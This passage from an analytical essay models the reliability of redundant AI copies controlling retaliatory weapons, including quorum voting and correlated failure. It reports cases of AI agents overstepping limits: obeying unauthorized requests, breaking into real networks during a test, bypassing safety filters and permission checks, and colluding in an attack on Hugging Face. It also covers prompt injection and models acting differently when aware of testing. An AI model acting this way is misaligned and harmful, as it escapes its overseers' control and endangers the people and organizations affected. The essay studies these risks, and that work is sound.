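Wyman and Johnson explain why redundant software is more likely than machinery to fail all at once. Identical machines wear differently, so even a shared defect tends to make them fail at different times, and engineers can often fix the rest after the first breakdown. Redundant computers run the same program on nearly the same inputs, so they reach the same bug at about the same moment. Good quality control can make this worse by removing the small differences between units. At the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida, redundant controllers were supposed to abandon their self-tests if the plant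 needed its emergency diesel generators. A bug prevented this, and all of them happened to be in self-test when a test call for the generators came.

Variety is one defence against copies failing together. If a shared fault could disable a safety function, American nuclear regulators require a different way of performing that function that is unlikely to have the same fault. An owner of AI copies could likewise use models with different designs and training, though each new design brings its own chance of going rogue.

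Dividing six copies among several designs shows how the two effects balance. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in each design, independently of the others, and that such a flaw disables every copy of that design. If the attacker finds no flaw in a design, each of its copies has a 50% chance of surviving. Suppose also that each design has a 1% chance a year of going rogue, independently of the others, and that all its copies go rogue together.

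| Designs | Copies of each | Chance of retaliation | Chance of a rogue act in a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 88.6% | 1.0% | 0.876 |
| 2 | 3 | 95.5% | 2.0% | 0.935 |
| 3 | 2 | 96.6% | 3.0% | 0.936 |
| 6 | 1 | 97.2% | 5.9% | 0.914 |

Most of the benefit comes from adding a second design. Three designs give almost exactly the same margin as two, and six do worse than two. The owner would do better still with two designs and ten copies of each, for a margin of 0.970, because under these assumptions extra copies of an existing design don't raise the chance of a rogue act. But a rogue act would then involve ten copies at once.

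A second design is likely to be worse than the owner's first choice. With three copies of each design, the second is still worth adding if its yearly chance of a rogue act is below about 7%. If the first design had only a 1% chance of containing the flaw, adding a second would help little, and the limit would be much lower.

The calculation assumes that different designs fail independently, which favors variety. Software engineers have long tried to achieve this independence by having separate teams write programs for the same task. *Modeling software design diversity* finds clear evidence that the method improves reliability, but rejects the assumption of independent failures and says the remaining dependence is hard to measure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says that versions could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would, if each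 is strong where the other is weak, but considers this unlikely in practice.

Wyman and Johnson trace much of the trouble to the specification. If it is wrong, every team that follows it builds in the same error. Shared equipment can also undo the benefit of using different software. The Space Shuttle had four identical main computers and a fifth that ran different software, but all five took their timing from one clock. Minutes before one launch, a synchronization problem made the four main computers appear to fail, and the controllers called off the launch.

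AI copies with varied designs could still fail together, because they would all follow one owner's definition of an attack and might rely on the same sensors to detect one. If the definition wrongly covered a power failure, or the sensors falsely detected missiles, designs with nothing else in common could strike together.

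## How often, and how jointly, AI agents act without authorization

The running example's 1% chance that each copy commits a rogue act in a year is only an illustration. No public source reports a test of AI copies that controlled real weapons. The nearest evidence comes from AI agents that do office work, write code or attempt hacking exercises. Researchers have measured how often these agents exceed their authority, and how often different runs and different models go wrong together.

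### The same model in different situations

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 everyday tasks, such as changing a password or sending a payment, in nine simulated apps. They ran each task in its ordinary form and again with something added that might lead the agent astray. In one version, a person with no authority over the task asked the agent to change it. For example, the user might choose a new password, and a friend might ask by email for a different one. On average, agents obeyed the unauthorized person in 43.1% of these runs, compared with 0% of ordinary runs.

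The rate in ordinary runs is zero because those runs contain no unauthorized request to obey. A fairer comparison is how often agents changed data in an app that their task gave them no reason to touch. They did so in 0.5% of ordinary runs and in 24.5% of runs where a piece of text invited them to. Agents followed unauthorized requests about as often when the request concerned money or passwords as when they could easily undo the change.

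The model mattered too. An unauthorized request cut the share of tasks completed correctly from 91% to 67% for OpenAI's GPT-6 astra and from 92% to 25% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *r* therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, and a copy's yearly figure is an average over all the situations it meets. If 2% of an agent's runs contained an invitation to touch the wrong app, those runs would still produce half of its unauthorized changes, and an owner who tested only ordinary runs would miss that half.

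Runs of one model can also differ in the same situation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. If the rate were 21% and ten copies independently faced the same exercise, at least one would overstep about 90% of the time.

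In the other 34 runs, the same model stayed within bounds. Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies with the same weights and instructions can do different things. The copies share a rate of unauthorized action, which the situation can raise or lower for all of them at once, but chance determines which ones act.

The beta-binomial model describes this kind of correlation. Suppose a crisis came in one year out of 20 and gave each of 100 copies a 20% chance of going rogue, with no chance in other years. The fleet would then have a rogue act in 5% of years, but about 20 copies would act each time.

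### Rates from everyday use

Companies report much lower rates from ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes monitoring of the model's use within the company. The monitoring found the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

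A completion is a single response, so this rate isn't comparable with a yearly *r*. A copy that gave 1,000 responses a day would give 365,000 a year, so a rate of 0.01% would mean about 36 unauthorized acts a year. Most would be trivial. But if any of them could be a strike, keeping *r* at 1% would require a rate of about one unauthorized act per 36 million responses.

Rates also depend heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of runs, in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three of the cases, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth in a set it had missed, it searched about 481 million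 transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of 1 in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for the company to examine them closely, and the rest offered little or no opportunity for a break-in.

All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One human mistake was therefore behind all four cases. The equivalent mistake in a retaliatory fleet would be to tell every copy that a live alert was only an exercise.

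Outside manipulation also contributes to *r*, and Anthropic's card includes figures on it from the security firm Gray Swan. In these tests, an attacker tries to redirect the agent by hiding text in material it reads. The attacker's chance of success against Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, was 0.6% with one attempt, 4.9% with ten and 6.5% with fifteen. The formula for at least one rogue act, which assumes that attempts are independent, gives about 5.8% with ten and 8.6% with fifteen. The measured risk grows nearly as fast, but falls short because some targets are easier than others.

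A harder test shows how much vulnerability can vary between targets. Gray Swan made 200 attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 in each of 40 coding scenarios. The model's safety filters sent most of the requests to an older model. About 9% of all attacks succeeded, but none succeeded in nine of the scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the chance of a given one resisting all 200 attacks would have been less than one in 100 million.

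### How much testing a low rate needs

In that test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those requests succeeded. A result of zero failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If each of *m* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

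*p* ≈ 3/*m*,

because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*m*, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. This makes 3/*m* a 95% upper bound. For 369 clean answers, the bound is 0.8%. It is less secure than it looks, because the trials came from only 40 scenarios and the filters had already removed the requests they found most suspicious.

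Suppose an owner wants at most a 1% yearly chance of a rogue act from ten copies. Each copy's *r* must be no more than about 0.1%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 copy-years without a rogue act. Ten copies would need 300 years to reach that total. A larger fleet would need just as long, because it gathers copy-years faster but each copy must meet a stricter limit. A single rogue act during the test would raise the requirement for the ten copies to about 4,700 copy-years.

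Running thousands of extra copies for one year would do little to speed up testing if the copies share a rate, because their records would overlap. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of copies provides at most as much evidence as ten independent ones. Ten copy-years without an unauthorized act only show that *r* is below about 26%.

The record also covers only one version of the model. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced their successors on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Gathering 3,000 copy-years in those ten weeks would have taken about 16,000 copies. A military could keep an old version in service for decades, as it does with missiles, but it would forgo any later improvements in safety and ability.

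Simulation could avoid the long wait. If copies went rogue only during false alarms, and each copy met one false alarm a year, 3,000 simulated alarms could replace 3,000 copy-years of observation and might take an afternoon. But the simulated alarms would have to resemble real ones, including whatever might tempt a copy to act without authorization. If no copy went rogue in 3,000 simulated ordinary days, that would be little evidence of how copies would respond to a convincing order from someone without authority.

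The copies may also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's reviewers inspect a model's internal workings to judge whether awareness of a test affected its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), citing the card for Mythos 5.2, reports that such awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If an owner discarded 43% of 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.18%. That loss would be modest only if the remaining runs were representative of real use. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

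Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that some misbehaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. In the card for Mythos 5.1, the company says that outside testers, not its own evaluations, caught the recent incidents. It also says that its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, both of which would be involved in keeping a fleet on alert for years.

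### Estimating events too rare to observe

To keep *r* below 0.1%, a copy that gives 1,000 responses a day can give at most about one rogue response in 365 million. Finding even one by ordinary testing would take hundreds of millions of responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to estimate chances this small with far fewer samples.

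They estimate the probability of a rare, unwanted output using a form of *importance sampling*. They adjust a copy of the model's weights until it often produces the output. They then count each appearance as a fraction of a hit, equal to the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an output has a one in a million chance under the original model and a one in two chance under the altered one, about half of the samples will contain it, each will count as two millionths of a hit, and the average over all samples will be about one in a million.

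Estimation is hard because a model can usually reach the same bad outcome in many ways. If the altered model finds only the easiest ones, the estimate will usually be too low and will occasionally jump sharply when a neglected one turns up. Yang and colleagues therefore penalize the altered model for differing too much from the original, and adjust the penalty during training according to how unstable the estimate looks.

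They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they had worked out separately. In their most easily checked group, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities below one in 10 million, even counting the computation used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates for events that rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

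Accuracy to within a factor of 16 is good for an event that plain sampling would almost never find, but with an estimate of 0.1%, the true rate could still be anywhere from 0.006% to 1.6%. The two models were also tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). And the method measures how often chance alone leads to a bad output for one fixed input, so an owner would still have to think of the situations in which the rate is 50 times as high and test each one.

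### An unknown rate that every copy shares

An owner's uncertainty about *r* has the same effect as correlation between the copies. Even if the copies act independently for any given *r*, each one's behaviour gives the owner evidence about the rest. Suppose the evidence makes *r* equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, for an average of 1%. If one copy then goes rogue, the probability of the higher rate rises to 95%, and the owner should raise the estimate for every other copy from 1% to 1.8%.

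With 100 copies, the chance of at least one rogue act in a year is 47%, compared with 63% if *r* were known to be 1%. The reason is the same as when the rate varies from year to year, but the long-run consequences differ. If the rate switched at random between 0.1% and 1.9% every year, the fleet would have only a 0.2% chance of going a decade without a rogue act, because good and bad years would average out. If the rate is fixed but unknown, that chance is 18%, because a fleet with the lower rate keeps it for all ten years. A fleet with the higher rate is almost certain to have a rogue act within the decade.

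This kind of correlation, unlike the kind a crisis causes, shrinks as evidence comes in. If 100 copies went a year without an unauthorized act, the lower rate would be 86% likely, and the owner's estimate of *r* would fall from 1% to about 0.35%. An owner could therefore start with a few copies and add more as their record improved, though this would work only as far as past situations resemble future ones.

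### Mistakes that different models share

There is far more evidence on whether models make the same mistakes than on whether they commit the same unauthorized acts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets. Two contained answers to multiple-choice questions, from 349 models on about 12,000 questions and from 71 models on about 14,000. The third contained 20 models' ratings of how well résumés suited various jobs. For the multiple-choice questions, the paper compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, which excludes agreement that comes simply from both being right.

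When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. In the smaller group, where questions had fewer options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to agree more. However, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

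More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. An owner who wants a varied fleet may therefore get less independence from two of the best designs available than from two mediocre ones.

The résumé data come closer to showing whether every copy will fail. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, all 20 would have rejected only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Not all of that is shared error, since some applicants were unsuited to the job. Similarly, ambiguous evidence of an attack would look weak to every copy in a fleet.

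In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They sampled 38 models five times on each question in ten sets of tests, because a model may get a question wrong in only two of five runs, and compared every answer from one model with every answer from another. For each of the 703 pairs, they scored how often both models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale from 0 (the rate expected by chance) to 1 (the highest possible rate).

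They then used file compression to measure how different the models were, based on separate responses to open-ended prompts. If a compression program can use patterns in one model's writing to shorten another's, the two models probably produce text in similar ways. The average score for shared failure fell from 0.167 among the least different pairs to 0.086 among the most different. When pairs were sorted instead by how much their responses differed in meaning, the average scores at the two ends were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

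An owner could use such a test to choose a second design without seeing inside either model. But even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether picking models this way makes a group more reliable. Their results on shared failure also cover only pairs of different models, so they don't show how alike two copies of one model would be.

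### Mistakes that copies of one model share

The clearest comparison between copies and different models comes from programming. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs.

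On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. This rose to 71.8% for unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. The gap between programs from the same model and programs from different models also roughly doubled on those inputs. That is a bad sign for a retaliatory fleet, because its most important decision would come in circumstances no copy had faced before.

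The researchers also grouped programs in threes and fives and took each group's majority answer. They compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| Source of the programs | Share of the possible gain with three programs | Share with five |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped, but gave less than half the benefit that independence would have. Using different programming languages helped less, and rewording the prompt hardly mattered. An owner who gave each copy slightly different instructions should therefore not expect to make the copies much more independent. The programs from one model could still differ in language and prompt, so exact copies might do even worse than the first row suggests. The study also used weaker models than the best now available.

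Failures that look different can have the same cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error. If two AI copies misbehaved in different ways, their owner might wrongly conclude that the faults were unrelated.

Lia and Dipta ran 13 of their models four times on each task, which gives another measure of how alike the runs of one model are. With all four of their hazards present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol succeeded in 29.5% of attempts. If its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once in four tries on 75% of tasks, but it did so on only 44%. In the beta-binomial model, this implies a correlation of about 0.6 between attempts at the same task. Much of this correlation arises because some tasks are harder than others for every run, and a difficult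 situation would affect a fleet in the same way.

### From wrong answers to rogue acts

In the formulas, ρ is the correlation between two copies' chances of striking, so none of these figures can directly replace it. The 60% figure is the chance that two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It leaves out how often only one model is wrong, which matters because a single mistaken copy is enough for a rogue act.

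The studies are most relevant to rogue acts that begin with a mistake. The question of whether an explosion was an attack or an accident has a right answer, and copies that share blind spots are likely to get it wrong together. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence about disobedience, because a model can understand its orders and still ignore them. Two models that fail the same physics question might respond quite differently to an unauthorized order.

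Wrong answers are also common, whereas rogue acts should be rare. Two models could make many of the same everyday errors but have unrelated one-in-a-million failures. They could also differ on most questions and still share a single dangerous flaw. In all these studies, every model received the same question. Scattered copies would receive different sensor data and reports, which should make their mistakes less alike unless the copies could communicate.

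### When agents are in contact

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated made contact with one another during a test, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were in contact and about 700 took part. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

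METR says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so we can't calculate a rate per agent from these numbers. They also don't show how much of the participation was due to contact between agents. The agents faced similar circumstances, so they might have joined without it, and those that made contact may already have been more willing to take part. Separating these explanations would require comparing the agents that made contact with similar agents that learned of the attack but could not communicate with the others.

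Even so, the share that joined suggests that a cascade through most of a fleet is realistic. The earlier example assumed that every other copy followed the first, which gave an average of 63 rogue strikes a year. If 90% followed instead, the average would still be 57.

Some kinds of harm require many agents, and larger groups may be more vulnerable to them. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a financial market in which agents trade and message one another over a social network. Some agents try to push up a price by spreading misleading messages. The simulated society "collapses" if those messages spread widely and the market also suffers a severe price distortion or shortage of buyers and sellers within 30 days.

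A society of 100 agents had an even chance of collapse when 4.7% of them, or about five, were harmful. A society of 2,000 had the same chance when 2.2%, or 44, were harmful. Larger societies could therefore withstand a greater number of harmful agents but a smaller percentage. If 3% of agents were harmful, a society of 100 would have three harmful agents and usually survive, while a society of 2,000 would have 60 and usually collapse.

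A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger society. In runs that stayed below the point of collapse, doubling the total number of agents nearly halved the severity of the disruption. Adding well-behaved agents can therefore dilute harm that works through persuasion or trading, but it would not dilute the harm from a missile strike.

Doubling the average number of connections per agent, which let messages travel more widely, lowered the share of harmful agents needed for a 50% chance of collapse by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents more likely to follow what others told them had no clear effect. For a fleet, this suggests that limiting which copies can communicate may prevent more harm than training each copy to resist its neighbours. The evidence is weak because most of the simulated agents followed fixed rules and only a few were language models. The result also depends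 on the type of harm. When the harmful agents faked trading volume instead, the society never collapsed, even when 12% of its agents were harmful.

Correlation makes the threshold easier to reach. If each of 100 agents had a 1% chance of turning harmful, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the chance that five or more did so from 0.3% to about 7%.

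## What a rule that several copies must agree does to the numbers

In the running example, the margin never rises above 0.926 because any copy can strike alone. Suppose instead that no copy can strike until at least *k* of the *n* copies vote to strike, which is called a *quorum*. A rogue copy then contributes only one vote, so *r* becomes the chance that a given copy casts a rogue vote within a year, and a *wrongful strike* requires *k* rogue votes.

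If each copy votes independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *j* votes is C(*n*, *j*)*p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* copies out of *n*. Adding up these chances for every *j* from *k* to *n* gives a *binomial tail*. After an attack, *p* is *s*, so the chance of retaliation is

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *s*ʲ *q*ⁿ⁻ʲ.

Without an attack, *p* is *r*, and the chance of a wrongful strike is

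Σ C(*n*, *j*) *r*ʲ (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

With a quorum of two, the chance of a strike is 1 minus the chances of no votes and of exactly one vote. For ten copies, the chance of retaliation is 1 − 1/1024 − 10/1024, or 0.989, and the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 − 0.90438 − 0.09135, or 0.004. If each of the ten copies could strike alone, the chances would be 0.999 and 0.096, so requiring a second vote lowers the chance of retaliation by one percentage point and the chance of a wrongful strike by nine.

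The 0.004 figure counts any two rogue votes in the same year, which makes sense if the copies are all judging the same false alarm. If rogue votes came at random times and each expired after a day, two would overlap only about once in 40,000 years.

An extra copy changes the outcome only when exactly *k* − 1 of the others vote and it supplies the last vote needed. It therefore raises the margin as long as

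*s*ᵏ*q*ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ > *r*ᵏ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹,

and the best number of copies is

*k* − 1 + *k* ln(*s* / *r*) / ln[(1 − *r*) / *q*],

rounded up. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) treats the same problem for components that can fail open or closed. In the running example, the results are as follows.

| Votes required | Best number of copies | Chance of retaliation | Chance of a wrongful strike in a year | Margin |
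|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 98.4% | 5.9% | 0.926 |
| 2 | 13 | 99.83% | 0.72% | 0.991 |
| 3 | 20 | 99.98% | 0.10% | 0.999 |
| 4 | 26 | 99.996% | 0.013% | 0.9998 |

When each copy could retaliate on its own, no number of copies could deter a rival whose gain is 0.95 times its loss. With a quorum of two, eight copies deter it.

A fleet of six or fewer copies has a larger margin if each copy can strike alone than if several must agree. But if it would take two surviving copies to do enough damage to deter the rival anyway, requiring two votes doesn't make retaliation less reliable.

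### How many votes to require

The copies' votes and silences are evidence about whether there has been an attack. In the running example, a copy is 50 times as likely to vote if there has been an attack (*s* / *r*), and about half as likely to stay silent (*q* / (1 − *r*)). With ten copies, one vote and nine silences are about nine times as likely if there has been no attack. Two votes and eight silences are about eleven times as likely if there has been an attack, so the best quorum for ten copies is two.

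Sah turns this comparison into a formula that also allows for unequal harm. With *A* again as the expected yearly loss from unanswered attacks, and *B* as the loss from a wrongful strike, the best quorum is

(*n* ln[(1 − *r*) / *q*] + ln(*B* / *A*)) / ln[*s*(1 − *r*) / (*rq*)],

rounded up. When *A* equals *B*, this is about 15% of the fleet in the running example: one vote for up to six copies, two for seven to 13, and three for 14 to 20.

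Harm has little effect on the best quorum, which depends only on the logarithm of harm. Making *B* a hundred times as large as *A* adds just one vote, so ten copies should require three votes. That extra vote can make the fleet worth having. At this ratio, an owner was better off with no copies if each could strike alone, but ten copies with a quorum of three would cut the expected loss by 93%.

Counting votes is the best way to combine them only under certain conditions, which *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* examines using relay circuits and juries as examples. If the copies are identical and independent, the count contains all the relevant evidence. If some copies have better sensors, their votes should carry more weight.

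### Why both errors shrink as the fleet grows

When any copy could strike alone, a larger fleet always meant more risk. Requiring a fixed share of the copies to agree removes that problem. In the next table, the share is 20%.

| Copies | Votes required | Chance of no retaliation | Chance of a wrongful strike in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.1% | 0.43% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.13% | 1 in 23,000 |
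| 40 | 8 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 170 million |

The share of copies that vote to retaliate varies less in a larger fleet. After an attack it averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points for ten copies and 5 for a hundred. A required share of 20% is therefore about two standard deviations below the average with ten copies and six below it with a hundred. Without an attack, the share stays close to 1%, and 20% is more standard deviations above the average in a larger fleet. The same is true of any required share between *r* and *s* if the copies are independent.

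As the number of copies grows, the change from "almost never strikes" to "almost always strikes" becomes more abrupt. For a system that needs *k* of its *n* components, Rossignol's *Arbitrary Threshold Widths for Monotone Symmetric Properties* places this change where each component's chance equals *k*/*n*, and shows that its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 100 copies and a quorum of 20, the chance of a strike rises from 5% to 95% as each copy's chance of voting to strike rises from about 14% to 27%. With 10,000 copies and the same 20% quorum, that range would be only about 1.3 points wide.

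An abrupt threshold is dangerous for an owner who misjudges *s*. Suppose the owner requires 40% of the copies to agree. If *s* is 0.5, increasing the number of copies from 20 to 100 raises the chance of retaliation from 87% to 98%. If *s* is really 0.3, the same increase lowers the chance from 23% to 2%.

The formulas can also produce probabilities too small to believe. With a hundred copies and a quorum of 15, they give each error a chance of less than one in a trillion. Engineers once specified similarly small chances of an accidental launch for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. The US Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961), a safety review of the missile, objected that the chance of having overlooked the worst kind of failure was much higher, so probabilities that small "have very little meaning".

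### Survivors that cannot reach one another

A copy that needs a second vote to strike must have a working link to another copy, unlike one that can strike alone. If each survivor independently has a chance *x* of losing contact with the rest, only a fraction 1 − *x* of the survivors can vote, so *s* becomes *s*(1 − *x*). The next table keeps the quorum at two and assumes that the links work normally in peacetime, when a rogue copy might use them.

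| Chance that a survivor loses contact | Margin with 13 copies | Best number of copies | Margin at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 13 | 0.991 |
| 50% | 0.866 | 25 | 0.967 |
| 70% | 0.594 | 37 | 0.929 |
| 90% | 0.128 | 80 | 0.723 |

Extra copies can make up for a lot of scattered damage. Even if 70% of survivors lose contact, 37 copies with a quorum of two do as well as six that can each strike alone.

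Extra copies can't make up for the loss of the whole network. If an attack has a 10% chance of cutting every link at once, the margin for 13 copies under the quorum rule falls to 0.891, which is worse than the margin for six copies that can each strike alone without the network. The quorum is the better choice only if the chance of losing every link is below about 6.5%, and an attacker who knows about the quorum has a strong incentive to target the network.

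The owner could let a copy strike alone when it can reach no other. Suppose that in one year out of ten the copies face a false alarm while a network fault isolates them from each other. With the same 10% chance that an attack cuts every link, this exception raises the margin for 13 copies from 0.891 to 0.980. But an isolated copy also lacks the other copies' evidence, so it may be more likely to strike by mistake. If each copy were ten times as likely to do so when isolated, the margin would be 0.917, and the owner would again do better with six copies acting alone.

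### How Minuteman launch centers vote

The Minuteman force uses a quorum of this kind. Two officers in an underground launch control center must act together to send one launch vote, and a launch takes two votes from separate crews, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. One center therefore can't launch on its own. Several centers can also override one that tries to block an authorized launch. Otherwise, each center would have a veto. If each of ten voters had a 1% chance of wrongly using its veto, they would block retaliation 9.6% of the time.

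A single surviving center might still be able to launch. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, which describes a preserved center in South Dakota, says the second vote could come from an airborne command center. The system has also had a back-up capability to launch on a single vote. An officer quoted by Wiese says one crew "can't launch by themselves", but this may describe only the normal rule.

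The airborne vote doesn't depend on a second center surviving, so one well-protected voter can do more for a small fleet than several vulnerable ones. Five centers with the same odds as the copies in the running example retaliate 81% of the time if a launch takes two votes. If one vote is enough, they retaliate 97% of the time but have a 4.9% chance of a wrongful strike each year. If a launch takes two votes and an aircraft that always survives can always supply one of them, the centers still retaliate 97% of the time, and the yearly chance of a wrongful strike is only 0.15%, assuming the aircraft's crew is no likelier to go rogue than the centers.

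Agreement among centers is also different from permission to launch. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, quotes an official history of a 1977 change that ended the centers' "independent launch capability", their ability to launch without word from higher authority. A fleet of copies that must retaliate after losing its leaders would need to keep that ability, so the quorum might be the only remaining check on its use.

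The shared network has failed at least once in peacetime. In October 2010, 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming lost contact with their controllers for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The fault affected all five of the squadron's launch centers. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the evidence pointed to a failed part, and that the centers' routine status queries had gone out of sync and jammed the system.

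### Votes that are not independent

A quorum doesn't protect against a common cause that turns every copy rogue. If a tenth of each copy's 1% yearly chance of going rogue comes from such a cause, the chance of a wrongful strike can't fall below 0.1% a year, however many votes the owner requires. With 26 copies and a quorum of four, the chance would be 0.11% a year, compared with 0.013% if the copies went rogue independently.

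Weaker correlation also makes a quorum much less effective. Correlation lowers the risk when any copy can strike alone, but it makes several copies more likely to go rogue together, which is how a quorum fails. At a correlation of 0.1, the yearly chance of a wrongful strike by 13 copies with a quorum of two rises from 0.7% to 2.9%. A larger quorum loses far more of its protection, judging by the earlier figures for ten or more rogue copies among a hundred.

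The US Air Force committee wrote that the usual assumption of independence was "not appropriate" for people in similar environments, though its only evidence was that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers came in spurts. It also didn't know how far groups of people might collude. Because 50 missiles could be launched at once, it suggested that two people were too few. Copies of one model are much more alike than officers are, which strengthens the case for a larger quorum but also means that each extra vote adds less safety.

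Copies that can send each other votes can also persuade each other. If each rogue copy has a 5% chance of persuading any given other copy to vote with it, the chance of a wrongful strike by 13 copies with a quorum of two rises from 0.7% to 6.0% a year, slightly more than for six copies acting alone. Requiring three votes from the same 13 copies would lower it to 3.6%. Moving to 20 copies with a quorum of three would raise it to 9.2%, because a larger fleet has more copies that might go rogue and more for them to persuade. The 5% persuasion rate may be too low, given how many of the agents in contact joined the attack on Hugging Face.

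Seeing another copy's vote can be enough to persuade a copy to vote the same way. In the earlier example with alarm scores, a copy was 95 times as likely to vote for a strike in a real attack as in a false alarm. If a second copy gave that vote its full weight and ignored the fact that the rest had not voted, it would lower its own threshold from 2.33 to 1.19, which would raise its chance of voting in a false alarm from 1% to 12%. If all the copies responded this way, a group of 13 with a quorum of two would strike in about 9% of false alarms.

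The committee recommended a simple barrier so that the two launch officers couldn't see each other during a launch. A fleet of AI copies could similarly hide each vote until every copy had decided, but if the copies can't confer, they have no way to talk one another out of a mistake.

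## How adding copies changes each copy's own odds

The best number of copies was six, assuming that *s* stays at 0.5 and *r* at 0.01 however large the fleet grows. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives reasons to doubt assumptions of this kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

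### Sagan's three ways for backups to backfire

An added part can fail in a way that disables all the others, as when one jet engine explodes and destroys the rest. In his version of this example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan assumed for illustration that 40% of engine failures would disable every other engine. Boeing used a calculation like this when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or four.

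Downer describes a simpler case, in which each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight and one failure in ten destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. A guard who secretly works for the attackers is equivalent to an engine whose failure destroys the aircraft.

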